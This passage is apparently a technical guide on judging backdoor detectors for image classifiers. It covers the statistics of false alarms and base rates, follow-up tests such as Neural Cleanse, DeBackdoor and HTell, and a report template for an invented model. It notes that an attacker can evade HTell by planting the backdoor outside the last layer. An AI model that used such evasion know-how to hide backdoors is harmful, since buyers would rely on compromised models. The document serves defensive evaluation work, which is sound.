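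Jindal and colleagues advise calibrating the threshold on known clean and poisoned models where possible, and choosing the value that maximises the catch rate minus the false-positive rate. This weights both rates equally, which rarely suits a buyer. Suppose 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, and lowering the threshold raises the catch rate by 2 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 1.9. The lower threshold is better by this measure, but among 10,000 models it catches two more backdoors and causes 188 more false alarms.

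### What 30 clean models can show

Suppose a threshold flags none of 30 clean models. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)^30. The one-sided 95% limit is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095, or 9.5%.

A test that flags none of 30 clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate of almost one in ten. The limit is the same if the tester sets the threshold at the highest of the 30 scores. Similarly, a test that catches all of 30 backdoored models could have a true catch rate as low as 90.5%.

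| Clean models tested | Limit if the test flags none | Limit if it flags one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The tester needs 59 clean models without a false positive to get the limit below 5%, and 299 to get it below 1%. One of BProm's small ResNet18 shadow models takes 14 minutes, so 299 models at that rate would take about 70 hours. Fully trained models would take longer.

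Repeated runs on the same model don't count as extra models. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* reports percentages over 50 trials, which come from ten models with five random seeds each. Its best detector raised a false alarm in two of the 50 trials on clean CIFAR-10 models. If the trials were 50 separate models, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate would be about 12%. But if both alarms came from the same model, then one of the ten clean models caused an alarm, and the limit is 39%.

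### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, and that the test catches all of these but also flags 5% of clean models. Among 10,000 models, it correctly flags 100 and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 100 of the 595 alarms, or 17%, are right. In general,

share of alarms that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of models with a backdoor (the base rate), s is the catch rate and f is the false-positive rate. The table assumes that the test catches every backdoor.

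| Base rate | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 9.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 17% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 69% | 54% |

The last column uses the limit for 30 clean models that produced no false positives. A tester usually has to guess the base rate, and it makes sense to guess higher for an anonymous upload than for a model from a supplier with a long record. In either case, an alarm is a reason to look further, but it proves little if the base rate is low.

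### What a second alarm adds

The effect of more evidence is easiest to see in odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × s / f.

With a base rate of 1 in 100, the odds of a backdoor start at 1 to 99. An alarm from a test with s = 100% and f = 5% multiplies them by 20, which gives the 17% above. If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, an alarm from it multiplies the odds by 20 again and raises the probability of a backdoor to 80%.

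Two BProm runs with different external data may be far from independent, because they share the suspect model and often the reserved data and shadow models. For example, if adversarial training makes a clean model hard to adapt to photographs, the model will probably be hard to adapt to house numbers too. If the second run has a 5% chance of flagging a clean model that the first run flagged, the probability of a backdoor after two alarms is 80%. If that chance is 50%, the probability is only 29%, and if it is 100%, the probability stays at 17%, the same as after one alarm.

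Huang and colleagues don't report how often the same clean model is flagged with both datasets. A tester can check this on matched clean models. If the errors were independent, both runs would flag 0.25% of clean models, but showing that the rate is this low would take about 1,200 clean models, none of them flagged by both runs.

Requiring two alarms also lets more backdoors through. If each test catches 80% of backdoored models and the misses are independent, only 64% of those models trigger both alarms.

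### Steps after an alarm

1. Keep the model out of use and repeat the test with new shadow models, prompts and queries. Decide beforehand how to combine the runs, for example by taking the median score, and score the clean models in the same way. If a single alarm in five independent runs were enough to fail a model, a false-positive rate of 5% per run would grow to 23%. Training the shadow models for five ResNet18 runs takes about a day.
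2. Repeat the test with a second external dataset, chosen before the first result. If only one dataset gives an alarm, look for a problem with that dataset or its label mapping.
3. Ask the supplier how they trained the model, train clean models in the same way, and set the threshold again.
4. If the alarm remains, use a test that doesn't depend on adapting the model.

A buyer who can get an equally good model elsewhere may prefer to switch after the first step. The later steps make sense if the model is hard to replace or if rejecting it would damage an honest supplier.

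### Tests that rest on another principle

The table compares four candidates for the last step.

| Test | Access | Data | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights | Clean pictures, for example ten per class | Catches 0% to 100% of backdoored models and flags 0% to 90% of clean ones, depending on the study and attack |
| DeBackdoor | Queries that return confidences | 32 clean pictures | In one large comparison, catches 74% to 100% and flags at most 4% |
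| CLIP-Inspector | Weights of a CLIP model | About 1,000 unlabelled pictures | Catches 38 of 40 and flags 1 of 10 |
| Head random probing (HTell) | Direct input to the last part of the network | No pictures, but known clean and backdoored models for calibration | Catches 99.0% and flags 2.1% |

Neural Cleanse looks for a class with an unusually small trigger. In figures that Popovic and colleagues took mostly from earlier work, it caught 68% to 100% of all-to-one backdoors with patch or overlay triggers and flagged at most 2% of clean models. It caught at most 33% of backdoors that affect a single class. But in the experiments with five seeds, it falsely flagged clean models in 28% of runs on CIFAR-10, 38% on traffic signs and 90% on a 40-class part of Tiny ImageNet.

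Yu and colleagues report an overall catch rate of 47.2% for Neural Cleanse, but this can't be an average because it is lower than the rate on each of their four datasets. Weighting the four datasets by number of models gives a catch rate of about 56% and a false-positive rate of about 14%. If these rates applied and its errors were independent of BProm's, neither an alarm nor a pass from Neural Cleanse would be conclusive. An alarm would raise the probability of a backdoor from 17% to about 45%, and a pass would lower it to about 9%.

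DeBackdoor suits a buyer who can only send queries. For each class, it starts with a random trigger and repeatedly makes a small random change. It keeps changes that improve the trigger and, especially early on, some that make it worse, which helps the search escape dead ends. The score for a candidate trigger is the average over the clean pictures of

1 / (1 + e^(−λδ)),

where δ is the target class's lead over the strongest other class and λ controls how sharply the score responds to that lead. Popovic and colleagues define δ with confidences and recommend λ = 0.6. But a difference between confidences can't exceed 1, so the score could never exceed 0.65, far below the 95% threshold. They presumably used the raw class scores instead. A tester who sees only confidences can recover the same lead by subtracting their logarithms.

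A full search takes 10,000 steps with 32 pictures each, or about 320,000 queries per class. For 43 traffic signs, this is almost 14 million queries, which is manageable on the tester's own machine but not on most paid services. The great advantage is that a successful search produces a trigger, which the tester can check on new pictures. By searching with pictures from a single class, DeBackdoor can also find all-to-all backdoors, which are hard for BProm to detect. However, it may miss a trigger that is unlike any of the types on its list.

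Head random probing is much faster, at about 13 milliseconds per model. HTell uses no prompt, so a bad prompt can't cause a false alarm. An alarm would raise the probability of a backdoor from 17% to about 90%, given its published error rates and again assuming independence. A variant that compares a model's responses with those of clean models caught 693 of 700 all-to-all backdoors and flagged 8 of 210 clean models.

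HTell is less convenient for a buyer with one model, because Yu and colleagues calibrated it on 85 clean and 485 backdoored models. An attacker can also evade it by planting the backdoor without changing the last part of the network. This attack reduced the catch rate to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs. Probing one block earlier restored it to 92.1% and 89.3%.

CLIP-Inspector is for models based on CLIP, so it isn't a direct follow-up for an ordinary ResNet. It looks for a faint pattern that pushes unrelated pictures into one class. Jindal and colleagues usually searched 50 classes and always included the true target, whereas a buyer would have to search every class. Searching 50 classes took just under an hour, so searching 1,000 could take up to 20 hours.

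They also used the reconstructed patterns to repair models. Further training on correctly labelled pictures containing the pattern lowered the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 6.1%, with no loss of accuracy on clean pictures. The same training without the pattern left the attack success rate at 64.6%. A buyer with the weights and some labelled clean pictures may therefore be able to repair a model instead of rejecting it.

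All these tests raise false alarms too. Neural Cleanse, CLIP-Inspector and HTell look for one class that stands out, and a clean class can stand out because its ordinary features make it easy to separate. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* therefore suppresses each class's ordinary features during the search. Adding this step to MM-BD, the detector that looks for unusually large leads, cut false alarms from 14% to 4% of runs on CIFAR-10 and from 24% to 14% on traffic signs.

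DeBackdoor evaluates each class separately but has a related problem. On handwritten digits, it often found patches that made clean networks classify other digits as 8s. Some of these patches covered 10 by 10 pixels of a 28 by 28 image, enough to redraw the digit. Any follow-up test therefore needs its own threshold, set using matched clean models.

### What a report of the test should state

A report should let readers repeat the test and judge its error rates. It should also include any alarm that the tester later explained away. The left column below lists what to state. The right column gives an example for a model called SignReader-18. The model and all its figures are invented.

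| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Model | SignReader-18, a ResNet18 for 43 German traffic signs, version 2.1 |
| Access and scope | Queries that return confidences; all-to-one backdoors only |
| Reserved data | 4,300 photographs by the tester, 100 per sign, all inspected |
| External data | STL-10 and SVHN, with the choice and class order fixed in advance |
| Prompt | 4-pixel border; same search and limit of 200,000 queries for every model |
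| Shadow models | 10 clean and 10 with BadNets backdoors, new for each run |
| Decision rule | Median of three runs; threshold at the highest median among 59 clean models |
| First result | Alarm on both datasets: 0.74 on STL-10 (threshold 0.61) and 0.70 on SVHN (threshold 0.63) |
| Prompted accuracy | 17% on STL-10, against 24% to 33% for the 59 clean models |
| Supplier's explanation | Adversarial training |
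| New comparison | 59 adversarially trained clean models; STL-10 scores from 0.48 to 0.83, with 20 at 0.74 or higher |
| Revised result | No alarm on STL-10 at the new threshold of 0.83; p = 21/60 = 0.35 |
| Error rates | False positives: at most 5%. Catch rate: 18 of 30, so at least 43% (both limits at 95% confidence) |
| Other test | DeBackdoor with patches and overlays: best score 44%, against up to 52% for clean models |
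| Assumed base rate | 1 in 100 |
| Verdict | No evidence of an all-to-one backdoor; other kinds outside the scope |
| Decision | Trial use without control of a vehicle; new test after any retraining |

In this example, the second dataset repeated the false alarm because adversarial training affected both runs. The new threshold removes the alarm but also weakens the test. With a catch rate of 60%, a pass lowers the probability of a backdoor only from 1% to about 0.4%. The supplier could also have invented the adversarial training to explain the alarm, so the tester should check whether small deliberate changes to a picture fool SignReader-18 less easily than they fool a model with standard training.
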